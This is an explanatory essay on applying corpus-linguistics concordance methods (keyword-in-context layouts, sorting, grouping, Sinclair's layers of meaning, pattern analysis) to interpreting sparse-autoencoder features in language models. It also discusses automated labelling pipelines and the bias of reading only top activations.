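# Corpus linguistics methods for interpreting language model features

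## Features, concordances and the problem they share

Corpus linguistics is the study of language through large collections of real text, called corpora. Its oldest tool is the concordance, a list of the places where a word occurs, each with the text around it, which linguists use to work out what the word means. Interpretability researchers have a similar task. They try to establish what particular patterns stand for in the numbers inside a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text. They usually collect the passages on which a pattern is strongest and look for what those passages have in common. Researchers in both fields infer a meaning from a list of examples, and the quality of the inference depends on the list and how it is read. Corpus linguists have worked on this problem for decades, but language model researchers met it more recently and have mostly dealt with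 it on their own.

### What a feature is

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, which is the model's internal activity at that point. The individual positions in the list are called neurons, and most of them are hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each property. This works because each property is rare in text, so properties that share neurons seldom occur together.

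A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that researchers treat as standing for one property of the input. To find features they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes how strongly feature *i* responds at a token:

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

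Here x is the model's activity at that token, W_e is a table of learned weights with one row for each feature, and b_d and b_e are learned offsets. ReLU turns any negative number into zero, so a sum of 2.3 for feature *i* gives an activation of 2.3, while a sum of −0.7 gives zero and the feature does not fire. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's fixed direction d_i by its activation and adds up the results, so that x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x)d_i. Training reduces the error of this reconstruction while penalising the total activation, which leaves most features at zero on most tokens.

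Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activity from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They learned sets of 512 to 131,072 features and looked most closely at a set of 4,096, of which 168 never fired on 100 million examples. Research has since moved to far larger models and a wide range of uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from 2026, covers uses including retrieval, text analytics and speech, and cautions that a feature can be useful in a classifier without revealing what the original model computes.

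This training produces numbered directions without reference to words or concepts, and any description comes afterwards. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has a page for feature 26135 in the first layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. The page is headed with the label "occurrences of the word 'works'", which GPT-4o mini wrote. It lists the labelling method and the corpus used for the display, which is 32,768 passages of 128 tokens each (about 4.2 million tokens) from the Pile, a public collection. It also has places for the features with the most similar directions and the neurons whose activity correlates with this feature's. The interface that Bricken and colleagues published shows example passages at several levels of activation, the output tokens that a feature makes more or less likely, and how the model's predictions change when the feature is switched off.

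The label at the top of such a page is inferred mainly from the examples below it. Few people check these labels, and few could check many of them, because Neuronpedia now holds more than five terabytes of activations, labels and related data, including Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models.

### How researchers label a feature

At first people read the examples themselves. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work for language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model, and scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. They reported that just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and that the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also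 wrote worse explanations than people did. Other researchers still adopted the procedure, and they applied it to features when sparse autoencoders arrived later that year. In a survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) list ten studies that score explanations as Bills and colleagues did.

The pipeline has four steps. Researchers first run a corpus through the model and record every feature's activation at every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used 10 million tokens of web text, cut into stretches of 256 tokens. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of features per layer never fired on this text, but the figure fell to 1% when they switched to a corpus closer to the training data.

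Next, researchers choose examples, usually the top activations, which are the passages where the feature responds most strongly. One standard method keeps the top five and another keeps the top twenty. A label based only on these passages can fit the strongest cases and miss the rest, so Paulo and colleagues also drew examples from other parts of the activation range. They used forty examples per feature, each 32 tokens long.

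A language model called the explainer then reads the examples and writes the label. Bills and colleagues gave it a column of tokens with a number beside each. In a July 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI presented the examples as running text, with marks around the tokens on which the feature fires.

Last, another model, the scorer, receives the label and some passages and has to work out from the label alone where the feature fires. Four scores are in common use:

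- Simulation: the scorer predicts the activation at every token of a passage, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations, with zero as the level of chance.
- Detection: the scorer separates whole passages on which the feature fires from passages on which it does not, and 0.5 is the level of chance.
- Fuzzing: the scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks sit on the tokens where the feature really fires.
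- Purity: the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the labelled concept, and the score is high if the passages with the highest activations are the ones that express it.

Puri, Jain and colleagues introduced purity in this form in *FADE* (2025). The scorer gives each passage 0, 1 or 2, and they discard the doubtful 1s. They rank the remaining passages by activation and, at each passage that expresses the concept, calculate the share of passages down to that point that express it. Purity is the mean of these shares, known as the average precision. Suppose that five passages remain and the first, second and fourth express the concept. The shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the purity is 0.92. If the three passages came third, fourth and fifth instead, the shares would be 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and the purity 0.48.

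Cost explains much of the move away from simulation. EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost $4,700 by simulation and $125 by detection or fuzzing. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested all four methods and found that choices such as the corpus and the random draw of examples affected the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did.

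### Concordances

People made the same kind of list for the Bible long before computers. In the 1230s Dominican friars in Paris, under Hugh of Saint-Cher, compiled a concordance to the Latin Bible that gave only the places where each word occurred. Readers had to look up every passage to see how a word was used, and English friars in the same house soon produced a version that quoted the surrounding words. Alexander Cruden's 1737 concordance to the English Bible also quotes them. These were reference works for preachers and scholars, and their makers more or less took the meaning of the words for granted.

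Computers removed the labour of compiling concordances by hand. Roberto Busa, a Jesuit priest, began working with IBM in 1949 on a concordance to Thomas Aquinas, at first with punched cards. About ten years later Hans Peter Luhn, an engineer at IBM, devised the keyword-in-context display, which puts each occurrence on its own line and aligns the keyword in a single column. Luhn wanted to help scientists find articles by the words in their titles. Linguists adopted the layout because it also makes it easy to scan the words just before and after the keyword, which they call the node.

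The display is best known for its use in lexicography. John Sinclair and a team at the University of Birmingham, working with the publisher Collins, assembled a corpus of millions of words of current English and used its concordance lines to write the *Collins COBUILD English Language Dictionary* (1987). They took recurring patterns in the lines as evidence for a word's senses, whereas earlier dictionary-makers had relied on older dictionaries, their own judgement and quotations that volunteers chose as interesting.

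For example, Sinclair read many concordance lines for the phrasal verb *set in* and noticed that the things which set in are nearly always unpleasant, such as rot, decay and despair. A single sentence about rot setting in could not show this pattern, and fluent speakers do not usually mention it when asked what *set in* means.

The theory behind the practice, which is older than the dictionary, is traced in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth. Harris suggested in 1954 that words found in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. Firth, whose 1957 slogan was "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", also insisted on large samples of authentic language. Sinclair went further and argued that the unit of meaning is often a whole recurrent phrase. In 2008, Alessandro Lenci made the more guarded claim that inspecting enough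 representative contexts of a word may give evidence about some of its semantic properties. *The power of context* (2026), a study of near-synonyms in Hindi, quotes this passage. The comparison with features needs only Lenci's claim, which is hard to dispute.

A concordance is one of several ways to view a corpus. According to *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026), a frequency list suggests what recurs, a concordance shows how it is used, and a comparison with other texts shows where the recurrence is distinctive. The paper gives the example of the Arabic word for "pressures" in financial reports. Concordance lines, unlike a word count, can show whether the pressures fall on costs, liquidity or supply, or come from public criticism.

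### The hidden query

EleutherAI illustrated its way of marking examples with three short passages. In Luhn's layout, with the tokens on which the feature fires in the middle column, they look like this:

```
             and he was | over the moon           | to find
      we'll be laughing | till the cows come home | ! Pro
but really there's more | than meets the eye      | ! I'd
```

A page of text excerpts that activate a feature looks like a concordance with the search term missing. A linguist searches for *set in* and reads the resulting lines to find out what the phrase means. Someone interpreting a feature has the lines but not the query that returned them, and has to infer the query from the lines.

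The query is a row of the encoder's weights, and anyone with the model can run it on a new sentence to see whether the feature fires. But the row is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, applied to the result of all the model's computation up to that point. The query is hidden in the sense that nobody can read those numbers and state what it matches.

The three lines above fit the labels "idioms", "idioms in informal writing" and "idioms that express a favourable attitude". Choosing between these would require checking whether the feature fires on an idiom in a legal judgment, or on one that expresses an unfavourable attitude. EleutherAI gives a more precise example, a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" covers every hit but also many passages where the feature does not fire. The label "*stop* after *don't*" covers only real hits but misses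 those with "won't". If all the examples on the page happened to contain "don't", the second label would fit them perfectly, and a reader could not tell from the page that it was too narrow.

Reading more lines can correct a label. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looked up the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby Dick*, where Ishmael finds himself "growing grim about the mouth", and found four features of Bricken and colleagues' model that were noticeably active on it. One was automatically labelled as being about physical actions and states that involve force or effort, which hardly suits the passage. Its strongest examples included "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", so Grindrod concluded that the feature probably responds to verbs that go with parts of the body. He reached this better account as a lexicographer would, by noticing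 what kept appearing beside the verb.

In the same example, four features were active on one token. The other three were for forms of "grow", words in "-ing" and, less clearly, first-person contexts. Unlike a hit in an ordinary search, each token matches several hidden queries at once, so a pattern that a reader notices in the lines may belong to another feature active on the same token. Linguists also rely on the node being the same in every line of a concordance, as it is for *set in*, so that only the context varies. The node of a feature can change from line to line, as it does with the idioms.

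A larger difference is that a feature's activation varies in strength, while a concordance has no strong or weak hits because a word is either in a sentence or not. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their training data. Of the tokens on which the feature fired, 81% were in Arabic script. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5. The feature is a fairly good detector of Arabic if every activation counts as a hit, but it is excellent at high activations and mostly wrong at low ones. Two people who sampled different parts of its range could therefore disagree about what it is.

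Researchers have not settled how much the strength of a feature's activation matters. Paulo and colleagues argue for treating a label as a yes-or-no classifier, because features fire on fewer than one passage in 10,000 and so knowing whether a feature is on should account for most of the variation in its activity. Puri and colleagues likewise assume that a concept is either present in a text or absent, though they call their assumptions necessary simplifications that will not always hold. Bricken and colleagues, however, found that strong activations fitted their interpretations better than weak ones did, and they suggest that a learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the one they hoped to find. If so, weak activations are partly noise, and broadening a label to cover them would make it worse. Both positions seem reasonable, and the Arabic feature gives some support to each, since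 a yes-or-no reading gets the main property right but misses how unreliable the weak activations are.

The comparison also assumes that there is a query to find and that a person could write it down. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the early work that a neuron may represent many distinct concepts, or one that people have no words for. Other features make sense mainly through their effect on what the model does next. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model more likely to produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. A concordance of its hits would seem to have no pattern, even to a careful reader.

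### Which links already exist

Some published work already connects the two fields. Grindrod relates features to Firth's idea about words and contexts, but Grindrod's subject is the philosophy of meaning and he proposes no method for reading examples. In one of their scores, Paulo and colleagues treat each label as a "query" that should retrieve the "documents" on which the feature fires, which reverses the hidden-query comparison. They also instruct the scorer to act as a linguistics researcher. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) starts, as a linguist would, with known words that have both a slang sense and a literal one, and records which features of Gemma 2 9B fire on them in each use.

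The closest precedent is a proposal to write labels as search patterns. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) surveyed thousands of features by hand and designed a small formal language to describe them. Two of its basic terms come from linguistics. A "lexeme" matches all the forms of a word, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring", and a "field" matches words from one area of meaning, such as "red" and "blue". A pattern can also require a context, so that a colour word matches in a political phrase like "Green Party" but not in "green apple". In their tests, these labels were about as accurate as prose labels and much shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 for one of the usual methods. A label in this form is an explicit guess at the hidden query. But a language model wrote each label from the feature's top ten examples, so the borrowing from linguistics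 changes how labels are written, not how the evidence for them is chosen.

Searches of preprints and the web in late 2026 found no study that arranges a feature's examples as a concordance and analyzes them with a corpus linguist's procedures, although the searches may have missed one in linguistics journals or forums. Treating the firing token as a node, and the words around it as evidence to sample and count, is an inference from the similarity between the two problems. The inference is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured whether this approach leads to better labels.

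## Reading a feature's examples as a concordance

An analyst reads a feature's examples as a concordance by setting them out in Luhn's layout, with one firing per line, then rearranging the lines, grouping them and describing what recurs. Linguists developed these steps for words, and some need changing for features.

### Laying out the lines

A search for a word returns one clear node per line, but a feature may fire on several tokens in a row, as in the idiom "till the cows come home". One simple rule is to take the token with the highest activation in each unbroken run as the node. Where the node is only part of a word, it helps to print the whole word and mark the part on which the feature fired. Applying the rules consistently matters more than which rules are chosen, because an analyst who picks the node afresh in each line can make almost any pattern appear to line up.

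The next choice is the window, the amount of text on each side. Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025), in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, used 15 words on each side to study the verb "consider". To check that this was enough, they both read the same 300 lines and judged whether the verb, its object and any complement were visible. Between them they recorded only six cases in which something was missing.

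With a feature, we can check this more directly by deleting everything before the window and running the model again. If the activation drops sharply, the feature depends on something further back. This could easily happen, because a language model can use all the earlier text in its input, which may run to thousands of words, while an explainer often gets only a few dozen tokens. Some lines will stay unclear however long the window is. In *Concordancing for CADS* (2024), a study of concordances in discourse analysis, Gillings and Mautner skimmed 800 lines and then examined 200 of them. They found eight problems that make lines hard to interpret, including noise in the corpus.

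### Selecting, ordering and grouping

Analysts have long rearranged concordance lines by habit and seldom described how. The Reading Concordances in the 21st Century (RC21) project at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg aims to make the practice explicit. Dykes, Evert and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Concordances*, describe how the project's members examined the strategies in 40 published studies, ten each from lexicography, language teaching, discourse studies and literary stylistics. In *Reading concordances with algorithms* (2025), the same team divides the strategies into three:

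- Selecting keeps the lines that meet a condition and sets the rest aside. The condition might be a certain word near the node, a type of text or a range of numbers.
- Ordering changes the sequence of the lines. An analyst can sort them, for example alphabetically by the word before the node, or rank them by giving each line a score.
- Grouping puts related lines together. An analyst can partition them by a shared property, such as the part of speech of the word before the node, or cluster them by how similar they are to each other.

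A list of top activations is a concordance ranked by activation. This is one of many possible arrangements, and an analyst who uses no other will see only the patterns that stand out in it. For most features, it is better to start by partitioning the lines by node, which shows whether the feature fires on one word, a small family of words or hundreds of unrelated words. If the words are unrelated, the pattern is probably in the context.

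RC21's software library, FlexiConc, carries out these operations and records them in an analysis tree. The root of the tree is the full set of lines. Each selection adds a branch with fewer lines, and each new order or grouping adds another view of the same lines. Dykes and colleagues demonstrate this with 4,031 lines for "eyes" from Dickens's novels. They first shuffle the lines, then select the 276 in which the narrator interrupts a character's speech. They sort these by the words to the right and by the words to the left, and partition them by the part of speech of the preceding word. They keep the 211 lines with a possessive such as "his" or "her" before "eyes", sort them again, and bookmark the result.

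Another person needs only the path from the root to the bookmark to reproduce that view from the same data. According to the guide CLiC's *FlexiConc*, users of CLiC, a web application for studying fiction, can save the whole tree as a file and share it. The tree also keeps a trace of discarded lines, so if someone drops five inconvenient examples before writing a label, it will contain a branch with five fewer lines.

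An analyst can also replay a tree on a different concordance, leaving out any steps in which a person picked lines by hand. This seems especially promising for features because there are so many of them. A researcher could choose a sequence of steps using a few features, then apply it to thousands of others without adjusting it to suit each one. FlexiConc was designed for studying words, but it can already select and rank lines by numbers, and an activation is a number attached to a line.

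### Four layers of description

After sorting the lines, the analyst can look for the four layers of pattern that Sinclair described around the core of a recurrent phrase. One of his standard examples was "true feelings", and Dykes and colleagues teach the method with 25 lines for this phrase.

The first layer is collocation, the words that recur near the core. In these lines "express", "reveal" and "disguise" each appear more than once. The second is colligation, the grammatical pattern. All 25 lines have a possessive before the core, such as "her", "their" or "Do Thi's". The third is semantic preference, a tendency to occur with words from one area of meaning, even if no single word is frequent. Many of the verbs here concern showing or concealing, including "mask", "hide", "convey" and "let slip". The last is semantic prosody, the attitude or purpose that the whole phrase conveys. People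 mention true feelings mostly when someone is reluctant or unable to express them.

Each layer is more abstract than the last and depends more on judgement. A computer can count collocates, but a person has to decide that a set of lines is about reluctance. Linguists disagree about what semantic prosody covers, and some use the term only for a positive or negative colouring. They also disagree about whether a word takes on the colouring of its neighbours. "Soothe" and "ease" regularly occur with words for pain and distress, yet neither is an unpleasant word. If a feature fired on "soothe", the same words would appear in its lines, so the label "pain" would fit the lines quite well but would be wrong for the feature.

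### Eight lines from one feature

Take an invented feature that fires on the word "into". Here are eight of its lines, in alphabetical order of the word before the node, with the activation at the end of each:

```
1             the two countries drifted | into | war over a border  | 5.7
2       she closed her eyes and drifted | into | sleep on the train | 3.2
3         after the vote the party fell | into | disarray and lost  | 6.8
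4       the old theatre closed and fell | into | disrepair by 1990  | 6.1
5        he dropped the letter and sank | into | an armchair        | 2.9
6           within a year the firm sank | into | debt and closed    | 8.4
7            by spring the economy slid | into | recession again    | 8.9
8 after the drought the village slipped | into | poverty for years  | 7.6
```

If the analyst ranked the lines by activation, those about recession, debt and poverty would come first, and a reader who read only those might label the feature "economic hardship". The full set supports at least four other labels, one for each layer.

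| Layer | What recurs | Label it suggests | Lines that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collocation | "drifted", "fell", "sank", "slid" or "slipped" before the node | "into" after one of these verbs | 8 |
| Grammatical pattern | a verb before the node and a noun without an article after it | "into" between a verb and a bare noun | 7 |
| Semantic preference | nouns for states and conditions | entering a state | 7 |
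| Semantic prosody | a change for the worse that nobody chose | things getting worse | 6 |

All four labels are reasonable summaries of the lines, but they apply to different new sentences. "The spoon sank into the honey" fits only the collocation label. "The firm moved into profit" fits the grammar and semantic preference labels, but it has the wrong verb for the collocation label and the wrong mood for the last one. An explainer that has to write one short phrase will describe one layer, usually without stating which. Two labels for the same feature may therefore seem to conflict when they describe different layers of the same lines.

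The activations make the choice harder. The list of verbs covers every line, so it best explains where the feature fires. "Things getting worse" misses only the two lines with the weakest activations, so it better explains where the feature fires strongly. An analyst could reasonably report both descriptions.

The analysis tree for this exercise might look like this:

```
all firing lines (8)
├── rank: activation, highest first
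├── sort: word before the node
└── select: no article after the node (7)
    └── sort: word after the node
```

The tree shows that the analyst set aside one line, the one about the armchair, before sorting the nouns. A reader who saw only the label "entering a state" might assume that it fitted every line.

### Words after the node

Three of the four labels in the table depend on the noun after "into", and this creates a difficulty that linguists do not have. Most current language models process text from left to right. The activation at the token in position t can depend only on the tokens up to and including that one:

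a_t = f(x_1, x_2, …, x_t)

When the feature fires on "into" in line 6, the model has processed only "within a year the firm sank into". The activation would still be 8.4 if the next word were "profit" instead of "debt", so the noun cannot have caused the feature to fire, however regular the pattern in the words that follow.

The words on the right are still useful, because the model's task is to predict them. "The firm sank into" makes "debt" a likely continuation and "sleep" an unlikely one, and a feature may represent a prediction that a bad state comes next. If so, the nouns show what is being predicted. An analyst can separate the feature's causes from its predictions by looking for causes in the node and the words to its left, and for predictions in the words to its right. For this feature, the first search gives "'into' after a verb of sinking or drifting", and the second gives "a bad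 state probably comes next". The two findings are compatible, but only the second needs evidence of the feature's effect on the output, such as a list of the tokens it makes more likely.

Some labelling methods take account of this limit. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tell their explainer that a description cannot depend on words after the one on which a neuron activates. Many explainers receive text on both sides of the highlighted word, and without a similar instruction they may well base the label partly on the later words. The limit does not apply to models such as BERT, which process a passage in both directions at once.

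### Features with several uses

Lexicographers cannot define a word like "bank" until they have separated its senses. Patrick Hanks, who worked on the COBUILD dictionary with Sinclair, later turned this task into a procedure called corpus pattern analysis. The analyst draws a sample of a few hundred lines for a verb and assigns each line to a pattern. A pattern specifies the kinds of thing that go with the verb, as when a person fires a gun or an employer fires an employee. Hanks separated these normal uses from what he called exploitations, in which a writer deliberately stretches a pattern, as in a story about a boy who fires his imaginary friend. Lines that fit neither group go into a separate category.

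The procedure sorts the invented feature's eight lines into three patterns. In six lines, an institution, a country or a place passes into a bad state. Line 2, where a person drifts into sleep, and line 5, where a person sinks into a seat, each need their own pattern. These patterns and their counts are more informative than any single label. An analyst who prefers broad categories could object that all eight lines involve a gradual, uncontrolled movement into something, so the feature has a single use. Dictionary-makers have the same disagreement about words, and examining more lines does not always settle it.

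Researchers have begun to automate this kind of sorting. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) take 1,000 excerpts of 512 tokens for each feature from the top 1% of its activations. They convert each excerpt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use a standard clustering algorithm to divide them into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a label for each group from its 20 strongest excerpts. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI's project had listed as possibly having a single meaning, the labels described quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

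To score a label, Kopf and colleagues generate new texts that fit it and compare how strongly the feature activates on these and on control texts. The score is the probability that a text fitting the label activates the feature more than a control text does, so a label that scores 0.5 is no better than chance. They compare their labels with those from an earlier method, which for GPT-2 XL is the method of Bills and colleagues.

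| What they labelled | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| SAE features, GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SAE features, Gemma Scope | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five labels will usually beat a single label, so some of the improvement from 0.64 to 0.85 is to be expected. When Kopf and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that each neuron had five labels belonging to other neurons, the best of the five still scored 0.65. The real labels did clearly better, so at least one in each set tends to be good, but the average label is about as good as the earlier method's. For SAE features there is no clear gain, which may be because training has already separated many of the uses that a neuron mixes together.

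The method also always produces five groups, whether or not a feature has five uses. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar the five labels are and treat near-copies as a sign of a single use. They report that this measure agrees closely with human judgement, but they compared the two on only six cases, all judged by one co-author. The measure could also mistake one use for several, because labels can differ when they describe the same pattern at different levels. For example, "indefinite articles" describes grammar and "quantities" describes meaning, but a phrase like "a week" fits both.

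Clustering can merge uses as well as split them. Dykes, Evert and colleagues (2026), in *All eyes on eyes*, applied the same kind of algorithm to "eyes" in the British National Corpus, which contains the word 27,339 times. They made ten clusters for each of four types of text and labelled each cluster with the words that were unusually frequent within five words of the node. Many of the clusters make sense, such as one in academic prose about vision and physiology and another about metaphorical uses in history and politics. But when the team went back and read the lines, they found that one newspaper cluster of 96 lines, mostly about close attention ("All eyes are on Mr Brown"), also contains most of the examples in which "eyes" is a verb ("Dodson eyes $100m future"), a use that dictionaries list separately from the noun. The embeddings represent the general meaning of a line, so two lines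 can be grouped together even when the node has a different grammatical role in each.

PRISM's excerpts are much longer than a concordance line, so this problem may be worse there. An embedding of 512 tokens mostly reflects the topic. If a feature fires on one grammatical construction in recipes, court reports and football news, the algorithm may produce a group for each topic and hide the shared construction. Clustering short windows around the node, perhaps only the text up to it, would be safer, but Kopf and colleagues do not test this.

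NeuronScope groups parts of the explanation instead of the examples. GPT-4o first writes long explanations of a neuron's strongest examples, then splits them into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering algorithm puts similar conditions together, and the one nearest the centre of each cluster becomes a draft label. GPT-4o then revises each draft for up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the version that best predicts the neuron's activations. Liu and colleagues applied the method to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

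Revision raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama. This is good evidence that feedback improves the wording of a label, but it doesn't show that splitting helps, because the system without revision had the same groups. Liu and colleagues compare their labels with another method's only by showing a few descriptions side by side.

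Those descriptions give some reason for doubt. An earlier method had labelled one Llama neuron as responding to the names of certain American cities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope gives it three labels: the token "Rolla", towns with notable institutions or events, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. These are narrower and wider versions of one idea, and a lexicographer would probably treat them as a single sense. For another neuron, one of the three original explanations concerned words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final labels mentions calculation.

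Both faults come from sorting the descriptions without checking them against the concordance lines. If Liu and colleagues had assigned each line to a label, as Hanks did, they would have found that the three place-name labels fit the same lines and that no label fit the lines with "Compute". This step would add little work, since a scorer already has to match labels to passages.

### Who reads the lines

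The result also depends on the reader and on which patterns the arrangement makes easy to notice. In *Concordances on paper*, Nathan Dykes, a member of the RC21 team, describes a session he taught in September 2025 at a summer school in Erlangen for about 30 people, almost none of them linguists. Two groups received the same printed lines for "her cheeks" from nineteenth-century novels, sorted by the words to the left for one group and by the words to the right for the other. People with the right-sorted sheet pointed out that cheeks change colour, because "flushed", "glowed" and "grew paler" were grouped together just after "her cheeks". Sorting by the words to the left groups the lines about colour rising into her cheeks and those about tears rolling down them.

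This teaching exercise had no scoring or control group, so it illustrates the effect without measuring it. The mechanism is still easy to believe. The left-to-right limit makes it matter more for features, because a right-sorted list draws attention to words that cannot have made the feature fire. The lesson is to look at every set of lines in at least two orders before writing anything down.

For most features, a language model reads the examples, and corpus linguists have tested how well such models read concordances. In the best-known test, now old, Curry, Baker and Brookes (2024), in *Generative AI for corpus approaches to discourse studies*, gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, 106 lines for the word "homosexuals" from British newspaper articles about Islam and asked which lines linked homosexuality with Islam. A human analyst had earlier found eight. ChatGPT picked seven others, none of which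 made a relevant link; one was about the length of index fingers. It also misquoted a line, changing "made" to "move". When they asked again with a setting that makes the output less random, it returned five lines, only one of which it had chosen before, with a note that none was directly related to Islam.

In another of their tests, ChatGPT had to find questions in economics articles. Eight of the 42 it returned did not exist in the text, and some of those were statements to which it had added a question mark. It did better at sorting 72 keywords into themes, though it tended to go by their surface meaning. For example, it put "problem" under emotions, when members of the support forum used the word as a euphemism for an eating disorder. Brookes (2024), in *Concordance analysis is still something that humans do best*, observed that the results got worse as the tasks required more context,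 and called for new tests as the tools improved.

In the most thorough follow-up, Morin and Marttinen Larsson used GPT-5 to classify 99,406 lines for "consider" from two centuries of American English. The model first separated evaluative uses ("they consider him intelligent") from others ("she considered her options"), then sorted the 44,527 evaluative lines by grammatical form. The 143,933 judgements took under 60 hours and cost about $104. The researchers checked random samples by hand and found 1,440 of 1,454 judgements correct on the first task and 1,416 of 1,428 on the second, about 99% for each. In preliminary tests, accuracy fell when they put 200 lines in one request, with errors appearing after roughly the first hundred.

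The results differ from the earlier test partly because the models were better and partly because the task was different. Morin and Marttinen Larsson gave GPT-5 the categories, with definitions, examples and a grammatical test to apply. A scorer has a similar task because it starts from a finished label. An explainer has to find the categories itself, which is closer to what Curry and colleagues asked ChatGPT to do when they had it group its seven lines by how they linked the two subjects. It produced five groups. In *Generative AI in corpus linguistics*, Lee reviewed research up to July 2025 and found the same division. Models that applied an existing scheme came close to human annotators, although they struggled with words that have several functions, and the accuracy of open-ended analysis varied.

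Open-ended reading has had less follow-up. *TACOMORE* (2024) offers prompts for analysing keywords, collocates and concordances, with measures for judging the output, and applies them to research articles about COVID-19. *How humans and machines identify discourse topics* (Gillings and Jaworska, 2025) compares topic labels from six researchers and two chatbots, but the chatbots received only lists of words, while the people doing concordance analysis could read the lines. Neither study tests whether a recent model, given a few dozen unlabelled lines, finds the pattern that a trained analyst would.

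GPT-4's failures in 2023 are weak evidence about today's explainers. They are more relevant to existing labels, since many of those on public pages come from models only a little newer, such as GPT-4o mini. Some of the errors are also easy to guard against. A program can confirm that every line an explainer quotes is in the data, and a researcher can present the same lines in two orders to see whether the label changes. If it does, the label depends partly on the order, as it did for the readers in Erlangen.

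## Choosing which examples to read

A search for a common word returns more concordance lines than anyone can read, and many features fire on more examples than any explainer could process. Linguists call cutting the list to a manageable size down-sampling. *Two types of down-sampling in corpus-based work* (2023) explains the term for studies that start from a query and a body of hits. Interpretability researchers usually down-sample much more severely, and many of them keep only the examples that activate the feature most strongly. As late as July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues based each label on the ten sentences on which the feature was most active.

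### What the strongest examples leave out

Which part of a feature's behaviour the top ten examples show depends on the size of the corpus. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 will fire about 1,000 times in a corpus of 10 million tokens, so the top ten examples are 1% of its firings. In a corpus of a billion tokens they are 0.01%, and they are also more extreme, because they are selected from a hundred times as many firings.

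A random 1% of a unit's firings would resemble the rest, but the top 1% is stronger by design, so it also differs in anything that correlates with strength. Suppose a unit fires on recipes and legal contracts. Recipes make up 80% of its firings, with a mean activation of 3, and contracts make up the other 20%, with a mean of 6. If both sets of activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, half of the contract firings are above 6, but only about one recipe firing in 740 is. Contracts then make up 99% of the firings above 6. Someone who read only those would label the unit "legal contracts", which is wrong for four firings out of five.

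Bricken and colleagues noticed that many neurons that seem to have a single meaning in their top examples have several meanings in examples that activate them less strongly. The top examples can also miss a use entirely. When they searched the top 20 examples of every neuron in their small model for Arabic script, they found only one example, in one neuron. Yet the feature that responds to Arabic script has a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity follows the feature most closely responds to a mixture of languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

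### The Arabic-script feature

That feature is the best-documented case of a label whose accuracy depends on where in the range one looks. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because a program can recognise Arabic script, which has its own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. They gave each token a score:

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

Here s is the token or string, the upper probability is its chance of appearing in Arabic-script text, and the lower one is its chance of appearing anywhere in the training data. A positive score means s is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. They then sorted the tokens on which the feature fired by activation and counted how many at each level were in Arabic script, which is also used for Farsi and Urdu.

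This count produced the earlier figures, in which Arabic script rises from 25% of the weakest firings to 98% of those above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the script's 0.13% share of the training tokens, so the weakest firings are far from random. But three in four of them are on tokens that aren't in Arabic script, which a page of top examples would not show.

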